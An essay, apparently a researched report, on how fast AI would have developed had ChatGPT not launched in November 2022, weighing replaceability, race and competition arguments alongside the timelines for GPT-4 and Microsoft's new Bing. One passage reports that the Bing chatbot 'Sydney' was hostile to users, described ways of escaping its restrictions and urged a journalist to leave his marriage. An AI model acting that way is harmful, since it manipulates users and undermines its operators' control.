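# How fast AI would have developed had ChatGPT not launched in 2022

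## ChatGPT's launch and what it means to imagine it away

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that responds in ordinary language to what a person types. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the first version to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free website. OpenAI (2022) called the release a research preview, meant to gather users' feedback and reveal the program's strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT gained users faster than almost any earlier consumer product, and people often date the AI boom from its launch. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, credits the launch with sparking a technological revolution.

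That credit rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one event had not occurred and everything before it had stayed the same. Perhaps another company would have released a similar chatbot by spring 2023, in which case the launch changed little except which company's name is on the product. Or perhaps the investment, hiring and urgency of 2023 would not have come about without ChatGPT's launch.

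### A chat page on an existing model

ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. In training, the program guesses the next word of a passage. If the guess is wrong, training then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has about 175 billion such numbers and was trained on a large share of the web, Wikipedia and two collections of books, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). Such a model can translate, summarise and write, but its training rewards likely text rather than useful replies, and OpenAI found it hard to get GPT-3 to produce just what a user wanted.

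The company's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. For ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scores replies by how much raters are likely to favour them. It then used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, and repeated the process several times. In its launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that the chatbot was wordy, because trainers liked long answers that looked thorough, and that it sometimes stated falsehoods with confidence, because the reinforcement stage had no source of truth to check against.

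Little of this was new in November 2022. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 family, had finished training early that year. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), the chatbot's makers explained that OpenAI had already used the same method on InstructGPT, a model for developers released that January. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the push for the chatbot, told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between the models. Jan Leike, who then ran the company's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been open to developers for almost a year. VentureBeat's launch-day report, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, covered ChatGPT alongside davinci-003, another new GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had also tuned with RLHF.

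ChatGPT added conversational training data and a free web page that anyone could use without writing code. Liam Fedus, one of its researchers, thought the conversational data had made a big difference. Imagining the launch away therefore leaves every model in place but removes the free page, some tuning for dialogue, and everything that happened because so many people used it.

### A decision that nearly went the other way

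The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces ChatGPT to earlier research on WebGPT, a question-answering tool from December 2021 whose conversational interface the team borrowed. Kahn adds that one motive for building a chatbot was to get the steady human feedback that reinforcement learning needs.

Early testing had mixed results. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn in January 2023 that testers had not taken to ChatGPT as hoped because they did not know what to talk to it about. The Verge describes a trial with about 50 friends and relatives. Roughly a tenth used the chatbot every day, by Fedus's recollection, though two of them kept it open for 12 to 16 hours at a time. In March 2023, when they were explaining ChatGPT's success, Schulman and Fedus gave Heaven a more positive account of the trials.

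For a while OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it ran short of the right data to train them. Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison 2025) that Altman and his colleagues decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the general chatbot in favour of these specialised products. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told the magazine. They reversed course in November, after the alternatives failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion caused a stir across the field.

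Daily Sabah, citing four unnamed people, gives a different trigger for the launch. They said that in mid-November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to release a competing product as fast as they could. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude earlier in 2022 but held it back. OpenAI's leaders had previously considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 together with GPT-4, the stronger model already in development. The journalist Karen Hao also reports that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot led executives to launch within two weeks, but adds that Anthropic had planned no imminent release.

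Fedus and Christina Kim, another researcher on the project, emphasized a different part of the decision. They told The Verge that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or something more polished, and that Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release, with Altman's support. These accounts can all be true, since the team could have had a shelved product, a cofounder who believed in it and a chief executive who had just heard about a competitor. The accounts agree on the timing, as The Verge also dates the final decision to two weeks before the end of November.

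OpenAI was unsure about releasing ChatGPT until just before the launch. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* relays a CNBC interview in which Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled an executive meeting devoted to whether to release it at all. OpenAI was short of the chips that run such models and thought of itself mainly as a supplier to developers and businesses. On a podcast that OpenAI (2025) produced about itself, two executives, Mark Chen and Nick Turley, recalled that the company was still deciding whether to go ahead the night before the launch. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The approaching holidays served as a deadline. The board apparently had no part in the decision. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI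 that directors learned of the launch from social media, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports.

Most of these witnesses have something at stake. OpenAI's staff are describing their own judgement, and a happy accident is a more comfortable story than a race. The company was also raising money at the time, though it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. The four sources for the Anthropic story spoke for a report published in June 2026, when both companies were preparing to go public and their rivalry was in the news. Toner had been on the board that dismissed Altman. Still, the accounts agree that OpenAI had a working chatbot for months, doubted it, and released it at about two weeks' notice, and that much is fairly solid. The date therefore depended on a few people. Whether OpenAI released any chatbot in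 2023 depended less on them, given the March plan, though the company had already shelved its chatbot once and could have done so again.

### How many people came

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to attract many users. In an internal poll, most guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, according to The Verge. An account that Willison (2023) excerpted describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, with a highest guess of 100,000. Hao reports that OpenAI provisioned its servers for that number.

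The figure of one million users within five days is a company statement, which Brockman posted on Twitter. The far more famous figure of 100 million is an outside estimate. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that analysts at the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. The analysts drew on data from the web traffic firm Similarweb, which put the average at about 13 million unique visitors a day, more than double the December level. The bank estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users at the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

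Estimates of ChatGPT's early user numbers are rough. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, took a figure of 123 million from a UBS note and described it as both unique visitors and active users, although one person with a phone and a laptop can count as two visitors. In 2024, The Verge wrote that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after the launch, but gave no source. OpenAI did not claim 100 million weekly users until towards the end of 2023.

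The gap between 30 million and 123 million matters less for the counterfactual than it seems to, because even the low figure is 600 times the top of the range that most staff had guessed. However, investors and rival companies in February 2023 were reacting to the figure they had read, which was 100 million.

### Which launch is missing

"Had ChatGPT not launched" can describe at least three different histories, and people who disagree about the answer are sometimes thinking of different ones.

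The first alternative, and the one with the best support in the record, is that OpenAI waited for GPT-4, which the company had considered doing. The delay would have been three to four months, or less if another developer had launched a chatbot in the meantime. The public would have started with a stronger model, so the shock might have been even larger, but OpenAI would have lacked a winter of feedback from millions of users. People who imagine this case will tend to conclude that the November 2022 launch made little difference.

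In the second history, OpenAI offers no free chatbot for a year or more. It keeps selling models to developers, which is how Lightcap says the company saw itself, or keeps trying to build bots for lawyers and doctors. The effect on AI development then depends almost entirely on replaceability, the degree to which others would soon have done the same thing. Google and Anthropic were holding back their own chatbots, and any developer could have built a chat page on the models OpenAI sold. How long the absence would have lasted depends on how willing other companies were to risk a release, and reasonable estimates of its length can differ by a year or more.

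In the third history, ChatGPT launches on 30 November but attracts little interest. A few thousand enthusiasts try it, and the press moves on. OpenAI's own staff thought this the most likely outcome, and the host of OpenAI's podcast remembered Altman telling the company's Christmas party, even after several weeks of growth, that interest would die down. The effect on later chatbots depends on why ChatGPT would have failed. If it would have failed only through bad luck, because the right screenshots never spread, the next good chatbot would have had its own chance a few months later. If it would have failed because people did not want a chatbot, later ones would have done no better, and one has to imagine a public unlike the real one. A visible flop might also have discouraged rivals more than no launch at all. OpenAI's own team had been frightened when Meta withdrew Galactica, a science chatbot,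 shortly before ChatGPT's launch. This history may therefore slow the industry more than the one in which OpenAI waits to launch.

"Faster" can also refer to three things: the date the first mass-market chatbot appeared, the resources (money, staff and chips) that companies put into AI, or the capability of the best models. The launch could have moved each by a different amount, so each needs its own estimate of pull-forward, meaning how much earlier the launch made a development happen. In the waiting case, the first mass-market chatbot comes a few months later, but the best model of spring 2023 is hardly affected because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out.

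Extra resources turn into AI capability slowly. A company has to raise money, get chips, build data centres and run the training before it has a better model, so a surge of spending in 2023 would show in the models only later. User feedback can improve models sooner, and Chen and Turley say it became one of the main ways of improving them. But ChatGPT's popularity could also have slowed OpenAI's research, for some months at least, because chips used to answer the public were not available to train the next model. Altman said at the time that each exchange cost the company a few cents in computing, and OpenAI ran out of chips to serve the demand. It is not obvious whether the overall effect was to speed up or slow down progress.

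The answer also depends on why ChatGPT doesn't launch. A counterfactual should leave everything before the event unchanged, but the rumour about Anthropic came before the launch and, according to Reuters, helped cause it. If we remove Anthropic's chatbot to stop OpenAI from hurrying, we also remove a leading candidate to replace ChatGPT. The wait for a replacement will then look long for a reason that has little to do with OpenAI. Removing only the rumour is safer, because Claude still exists and Anthropic is as undecided as before. Alternatively, OpenAI might hold back for fear that chatbots make things up and embarrass their makers. Google and Anthropic could well have shared that fear, and if it was strong enough to stop OpenAI, it would probably have stopped them for a while too.

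The smallest change the record allows is that, on the night before launch, Sutskever likes three of the ten answers instead of five and Altman agrees to wait for GPT-4. Every other company still has the models it had on 29 November 2022, and the same reasons to release them or hold them back.

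## Three answers and the case for each

People mostly give one of three answers to this question, or some mixture of them. The first is that the launch was replaceable, because someone else would soon have released a similar chatbot. The second is that it set off a race that caution at several companies had been holding back. The third is that the launch changed who was building AI and how much they told one another more than it changed when AI capabilities arrived.

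### The launch was replaceable

By the end of November 2022, Anthropic had trained Claude, Google had its own chatbot, and the main methods had been published. Paul Christiano and colleagues had published on RLHF in June 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI had published papers on GPT-3 and on how language models improve with size. A company that wanted to build something like ChatGPT needed money, chips and good engineers, but it did not need to invent a new method.

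Christiano made the fullest case for replaceability in early 2023, in an online exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because most people had badly underestimated what language models could do. He expected them to realize this eventually, once they tried a good model, probably when GPT-4 was released at the latest. Christiano thought it reasonable to call the launch a really destructive decision, but he wanted to count its effect as investment that came earlier, rather than investment that would otherwise never have happened. On that basis both men put the effect on AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some stated level) in weeks rather than years, though Habryka's figure was several times larger.

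Christiano also objected to giving ChatGPT most of the credit for the boom. He argued that one could make an equally good case for OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, the decisions of Google's leaders or the release of GPT-3. If each of these gets credit for most of the growth in AI investment, the total credit adds up to many times the actual growth.

The objection is good, but it has a limit that also came up in the exchange. The variances of independent causes add up, but their effects need not. Suppose a hundred independent causes each push investment up or down by a tenth of its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a quantity strays from its average. Together they account for all of the variation (100 × 0.1² = 1), although the sizes of their separate effects sum to ten standard deviations. So ChatGPT and many other causes could each have had a substantial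 effect, but it is much harder for several causes to have each been decisive.

Habryka replied that nobody should treat the launch as overdetermined, that is, as something several independent causes would each have brought about. He said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own system for RLHF except Anthropic, which he did not want to count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. This is a strong reply to the claim that someone would have built such a chatbot without OpenAI. It is weaker here because Anthropic and its model would still have existed without the November launch, so only a rival's decision to release has to be independent of ChatGPT.

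Christiano had helped to invent RLHF and was answering the charge that his work had sped up AI, so he had a reason to want the launch to be replaceable. He attributed his disagreement with Habryka to outlook. He tends to think that fundamentals drive technology, and he thought Habryka saw events as more random and contingent. A century of research on simultaneous invention bears on which outlook is usually right.

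### What simultaneous invention can and cannot show

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. It concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple. He called discoveries made only once "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made them independently.

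Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. ChatGPT clearly met the condition about knowledge and tools. The condition about attention is more doubtful. Many people were working on language models, but few thought a free, general-purpose chat page was important to make, and OpenAI had shelved its own.

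Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, gives several reasons why different inventors so often make the same invention at about the same time. They respond to the same new demand, or to the same sudden fall in the cost of something they need. Most inventions are a small step beyond the previous one, and inventors draw on the same public knowledge and face the same physical constraints. Most of this fits ChatGPT well, which was a small step beyond InstructGPT that OpenAI took soon after the models had become good enough. Demand fits badly, because hardly anyone was asking for a general chatbot until they had used one.

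Howells and Katznelson argued in *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (IPWatchdog, 2011) that Lemley had his facts wrong on Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others. Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that their critique cast no doubt on his main claim that the famous inventors made important but incremental contributions, often at about the same time as lesser-known people.

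A more systematic count supports Lemley's general picture. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions dating from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for independent rivals to each. An inventor counted as a rival by describing a workable mechanism, seriously trying to build one, or producing a version that worked or nearly did. Potter found rivals for 105 of the inventions, and in 72 cases (38%) more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

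However, Potter's list includes only inventions that succeeded. It leaves out any that nobody thought of making, and any that three companies built but none released. The older lists have a further problem, because their compilers went looking for coincidences. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists prove multiple discovery is possible but don't show how common it is.

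Researchers who have tried to measure the rate across a whole field have found much lower numbers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to their current project. Clancy assumes the respondents were on average halfway through, and infers that this happens to about 2.5% of projects. A study of structural biology found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. The figure for American patents was about 0.02%.

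Clancy then applies these rates to an idea that a researcher drops. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. He warns that the calculation assumes a constant yearly chance and treats all ideas alike. It also does not apply directly to chatbots, which several companies had already built. But Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and much less common for others, and even OpenAI's staff did not know that ChatGPT would be big.

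Potter is not much troubled by this worry, because his list includes inventions whose importance people recognised only later, and the overall rate is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence until someone compares those inventions with the rest. An example from another of his essays, excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, supports the worry. The scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes had the insight to combine them.

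The time scale is a bigger difficulty. Potter's examples of multiple invention include Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine of 1882 and Charles Parsons's of 1884. A two-year gap hardly matters in the history of steam power, but it would cover almost everything that people disagree about in the case of ChatGPT. Even Kelly (2010), who considers whether a rerun of history would produce much the same inventions, discusses their order rather than their dates.

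So this literature makes it hard to believe that large language models could exist without anyone ever offering the public a good chatbot. It does little to show whether the delay would have been three months or two years, particularly since the missing step was a release and not an invention. Lemley's paper also contains some support for the opposing side. He suggests that fear of losing a race to a rival may speed up invention, though he finds the historical evidence for this far from uniform. If he is right, an invention that was coming anyway can still come sooner once the people working on it know they are racing.

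### The launch ended a period of restraint

Those who think ChatGPT started a race agree that other companies already had the models, and base their argument on it. Google and Anthropic could each have released a chatbot first but chose not to, as the heads of both companies have since said. Having the technology was therefore not enough to make a company release it. Before the launch, a chatbot that made things up could damage a careful company's reputation. ChatGPT made it riskier to have no chatbot, and executives who had refused for years to release one could no longer justify that decision to their boards.

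Garry Tan, who heads the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, holds a version of this view. So do critics of the AI companies on the related discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Some responded in January 2023 to news that Google would accept more risk in releasing AI. One saw it as evidence that competition between Google and OpenAI's partner Microsoft was eroding ethics and safety. Another observed that Google seemed to be reacting to a threat to its search advertising rather than to any idea about the long-term future of AI.

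*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, makes a more formal version of the argument. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it fails to follow through. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a long account of the model's risks, which might have signalled a commitment to safety. *Decoding Intentions* argues that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed this account. ChatGPT had spread a sense of urgency through the large technology companies, and competitors looked for ways to speed up or get round their own safety and ethics reviews.

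The paper contrasts this with Anthropic, which held Claude back until another company had released something similar, and so gave up possible revenue. It treats this as an example of an instalment cost, a commitment that the sender keeps paying for in the future. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, so she was criticising a company she helped to oversee. She had some knowledge of OpenAI from her position, but did not know about the launch in advance. The paper is about what companies' actions reveal about their intentions, and it doesn't estimate how long the restraint would otherwise have lasted.

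The best evidence that restraint could last comes from the period after June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers. Hao, who has reported on OpenAI, writes that the model excited researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies but mostly did not excite executives. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, were turned down and put together what computing power they could. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project without clearly explaining what the product would be and how it would be useful. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor put money into scaling without reservation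 until ChatGPT appeared.

GPT-3's abilities were public for almost two and a half years, but on Hao's account corporate strategy changed only after a popular product appeared, and then within weeks. This is fairly strong evidence that companies do not respond automatically to what is technically possible, though Hao also says that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, to put more resources into language models. Christiano would answer that GPT-3 was much weaker than the models of late 2022. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were poor. If so, executives' indifference in 2021 is a poor guide to how they would have reacted to GPT-4.

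The restraint may also have been less firm than it seemed. A LessWrong commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Unnamed people have since told reporters a similar story about the hurried launch. If a rumour about an unreleased product could end OpenAI's hesitation in two weeks, another might have done the same at Google a few months later. But Anthropic knew how good Claude was and still held it back.

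Some critics claim a much larger effect. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That may well be right, but it concerns a different counterfactual, a world without OpenAI, which would also lack GPT-3, InstructGPT and GPT-4.

It is easier to accept that ChatGPT's launch sped up rivals' releases than that it sped up AI as a whole, because a company can release a chatbot sooner without training a better model any sooner. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, called the resulting competition "a race to the bottom". The journalist who interviewed her wrote that the launch "probably pushed others to deployment", which seems about right, and gave Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 as the example.

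### The launch changed who competed, and how openly

Fewer people defend this answer on its own, but several reach it while arguing about something else. Christiano estimated a small effect on timelines and added that the more important effect was probably that more people would enter the field. Habryka agreed, and was at least as worried about the number of competitors as about the lost time. He thought that Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the heads of the existing AI laboratories, and that regulation would be far harder to pass with both companies committed to AI. Another participant was less sure that regulation would be harder, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals, and a sudden wave of impressive products might make the public want rules too.

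Timing is the main reason to take the argument seriously. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a model of that strength existed before ChatGPT launched, though the launch could still affect how many companies were selling strong models by the following spring. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023) describes a single week in March 2023 when OpenAI released GPT-4, Google opened its PaLM model to developers, Anthropic offered Claude by invitation, and Tsinghua University in Beijing launched ChatGLM, which chats in Chinese and English. All four came after ChatGPT, so they are not independent in the sense that Ogburn and Thomas needed. But at least OpenAI and Anthropic had trained models before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. The main change at those two companies over the winter was in their willingness to release them.

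China is perhaps the clearest case of new entry. Hao reports that Chinese companies had treated very large language models as one research project among many. Investors there became eager to fund these models only after ChatGPT gave them reason to think they could earn their money back.

The launch also seems to have made research less open. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 newspaper report, quotes Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher Google had laid off that January. Lee wrote in a blog post that in peacetime, publishing research helps the whole field grow, which suits a company with a large share of it, but in wartime a company also has to care how fast its competitors' share is growing. One researcher's blog post does not establish a company's policy, and Lee had just lost his job, but the incentive he describes is real enough.

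One of the main reasons to think the launch was replaceable is that Google, OpenAI and others had published their methods. If the launch led companies to publish less, later advances became harder for others to reproduce, and the timing of each would depend more on the company that made it. Less publishing could speed up or slow down AI development overall. Secrecy slows companies that are behind and makes them repeat work, but a company that expects to keep its results to itself may spend more on getting them.

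This answer is hard to keep separate from the other two. If the new entrants mainly repeated what the leaders had done, the launch changed little except which companies were in the field. If they bought chips, trained researchers and forced the leaders to hurry, the launch would eventually have sped up capabilities too, and the result would look much like the race that Toner and others describe. West adds that developing AI takes so much money and computing power that a handful of companies hold most of the influence anyway. There may therefore be more companies in the race but still few that could win it.

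### Where the answers part

Most of the disagreement is over five questions of fact. The most basic is how ready OpenAI's rivals were in November 2022. Habryka doubted that a company could turn a trained model into a product without a good RLHF system. He pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which was notorious for its hostile replies. He believed that its makers had trained it only to imitate good conversations, and that its behavior showed how much RLHF mattered. Christiano had expected imitation to work almost as well as RLHF. But Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about how the chatbot had been trained, so the episode is weaker evidence than he thought.

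Rivals with a chatbot ready would also have had to be willing to release it, and the evidence on their willingness is mostly what executives later said about their own decisions. Whether a substitute would have caught on is also debatable. Earlier public chatbots had not become mass products, and a cautious rival might have released something slower, duller or open to fewer people.

A rival had to pass all three tests to replace ChatGPT. Suppose, for illustration, that it had an 80% chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing all three would then be about 51%. With two such rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 76%, and OpenAI, with its March plan, is a third candidate. But this arithmetic assumes the companies are independent. If they all feared the same embarrassment, each added company would raise the chance much less.

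Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, and Christiano noted that start-ups working on language models were raising money at billion-dollar valuations. If spending was already rising steeply, the launch may have added little to it. Hao's account, however, suggests that spending changed much more sharply at the launch.

The remaining question is whether the industry would have made up any lost time. Someone could accept that ChatGPT brought mass-market chatbots forward by a year and still expect the best models of 2026 to be much the same without it, because chips and research would have kept improving. Someone who thinks the launch mattered a great deal has to explain why progress would not have sped up after a late start.

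## What OpenAI and Microsoft were already preparing for early 2023

In the mildest counterfactual, OpenAI does not release ChatGPT in November 2022 and waits for GPT-4 instead. How long the public waits then depends on two products already in preparation, GPT-4 and a chatbot that Microsoft was building into its search engine, Bing. In reality, both came out within four months of ChatGPT, but it is less certain that they would have come out on the same dates without it.

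### GPT-4 between August and March

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks published alongside it, states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. This presumably means pre-training, in which the model first learns to predict text, because OpenAI kept adjusting the model for months afterwards. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of research on ChatGPT, dates GPT-4's release to 14 March 2023.

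Most of GPT-4's ability came from pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) finds that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. Even without RLHF, GPT-4 correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. So OpenAI had already made this large improvement over the model behind ChatGPT three months before ChatGPT came out.

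The remaining work was to make the model safer and easier to use, which took six months of fine-tuning according to Fortune (2023). In August OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for harmful or inaccurate behaviour. It then trained GPT-4 with human rankings, much as it had trained ChatGPT, and also used a copy of GPT-4 to check replies against a written rubric, rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI's staff were still running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI was holding back a finished GPT-4 in November.

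OpenAI also collected replies that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false and used them to train GPT-4 to make fewer false claims about the world. On the company's internal tests, the launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding such claims. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the ChatGPT data from the effects of other differences between the models.

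OpenAI also worked on a related fault, in which the model added things that were not in a text the user had supplied. OpenAI had GPT-4 find and rewrite its own errors, which brought a 29-point improvement. That method did not need a public chatbot. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have been somewhat less accurate in March, or OpenAI might have spent a little longer on it, but the work did not depend on ChatGPT's users.

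### The plan for a GPT-4 chatbot

The best early account of OpenAI's plan is Kevin Roose's New York Times column of 3 February 2023, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reproduces in full. Three people with knowledge of the company told Roose that OpenAI had been working towards GPT-4 all year and that the model was nearly ready by mid-November 2022. They said OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it.

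Roose published this more than five weeks before GPT-4 came out, so his sources could not have adjusted their memory of the plan to fit the actual release date. But the "nearly ready" model took another four months to come out. Either the sources were too optimistic, or OpenAI found more to do once it had millions of users to support.

Little is public about the team that was to build these chatbots. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed the filings in Musk's lawsuit, reports that Altman said OpenAI's board "had been talking for months" about a chat product. He was answering the complaint that directors had not known about ChatGPT's launch, so he had a reason to stress how familiar the idea was. But the remark fits what Roose's sources said three years earlier.

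The filings also show that OpenAI was under pressure to earn money. Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents, wrote in notes from the time that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see this before making their next large investment. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team and its business for large companies. Leaving its best model unreleased for long would have cost it revenue. However, the same pressure could have led it to sell GPT-4 to businesses first and treat a free public chatbot as a side project.

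### Bing and the Sydney episode

Microsoft had access to a version of GPT-4 well before ChatGPT launched. Jordi Ribas, the head of Microsoft's search business, wrote in the company's *Building the New Bing* in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model the previous summer. He called it "game-changing" and said it had inspired his team to look for ways to build it into Bing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said this happened in early summer, according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. If he is right, Microsoft first saw a version that was still in training.

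Ribas had an interest in giving the new Bing a longer history, because when he was writing it looked to many people like a hurried answer to ChatGPT. But reporting by The Wall Street Journal in June 2023 supports him. People familiar with the two companies told the newspaper that Microsoft was already working OpenAI's technology into Bing when it learned that ChatGPT was coming, and that its employees worried ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing.

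Microsoft had been testing chatbots for even longer. It told Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. According to a post on a Microsoft forum, the chatbot, code-named Sydney, called one tester "irrelevant and doomed" in 2022. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* dates the rude replies to November 2022. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without such complaints, but later accepted that his team had missed some.

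It is unclear which model produced those replies. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had given ordinary users a crude version of the new Bing before ChatGPT launched. Microsoft's statement mentions only the earlier models. The similarity between the replies in India and the later replies suggests GPT-4 but doesn't establish it.

Microsoft opened the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview for desktop computers. Anyone could try some sample questions and join a waiting list, and Microsoft promised to admit millions of people over the following weeks. It described the model only as more powerful than ChatGPT. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* guessed the next day that the model might be GPT-4, which it was.

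Within about a week, users were posting hostile and bizarre conversations with the chatbot. It argued with people, described ways of escaping its restrictions and urged Roose to leave his marriage. Ribas explained that very long conversations could confuse the model, and Microsoft limited their length. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab", Fortune reported. That is hard to accept, because testers in India had already found the problem and described it on Microsoft's own forum.

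According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI advised Microsoft early in 2023 not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without training it further. Microsoft went ahead with the integration despite this advice.

### The delay if OpenAI had only waited

Sources told The Verge that Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February but moved the event forward by a couple of weeks to counter Bard, Google's chatbot. Bard was itself a response to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT probably led indirectly to the earlier announcement.

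GeekWire examined more than 200 internal documents from the Musk v. OpenAI trial and so far describes none that gives a planned date for Bing or GPT-4. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its own claims, which did not concern Bing's schedule. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026, the questions were mostly about money and control. An email from April 2022 shows that he was already worried about depending on OpenAI and feared that Microsoft would become the next IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported. He had good reason to want OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own products, but the email gives no date for adding them.

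The evidence for these dates is therefore uneven. The table measures the delay from 30 November 2022 and adds one longer case from the GPT-4 system card. OpenAI had asked experienced forecasters how its approach to releasing GPT-4 might speed up AI development elsewhere, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect.

| What the public gets first | Date | Delay after 30 November 2022 | Basis for the date |
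|---|---|---|---|
| New Bing, as it happened | 7 February 2023 | 69 days (2.3 months) | Microsoft's announcement |
| New Bing, as first planned | Late February 2023 | 83–90 days (about 3 months) | Unnamed sources who spoke to The Verge |
| GPT-4, as it happened | 14 March 2023 | 104 days (3.4 months) | Public release |
| GPT-4 after six more months | Mid-September 2023 | 288 days (9.5 months) | An option that OpenAI considered |

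The middle two rows are probably the best guide to the waiting case. They show a delay of three months or slightly more, assuming the plans of November 2022 would not have changed.

### Whether those dates would have held

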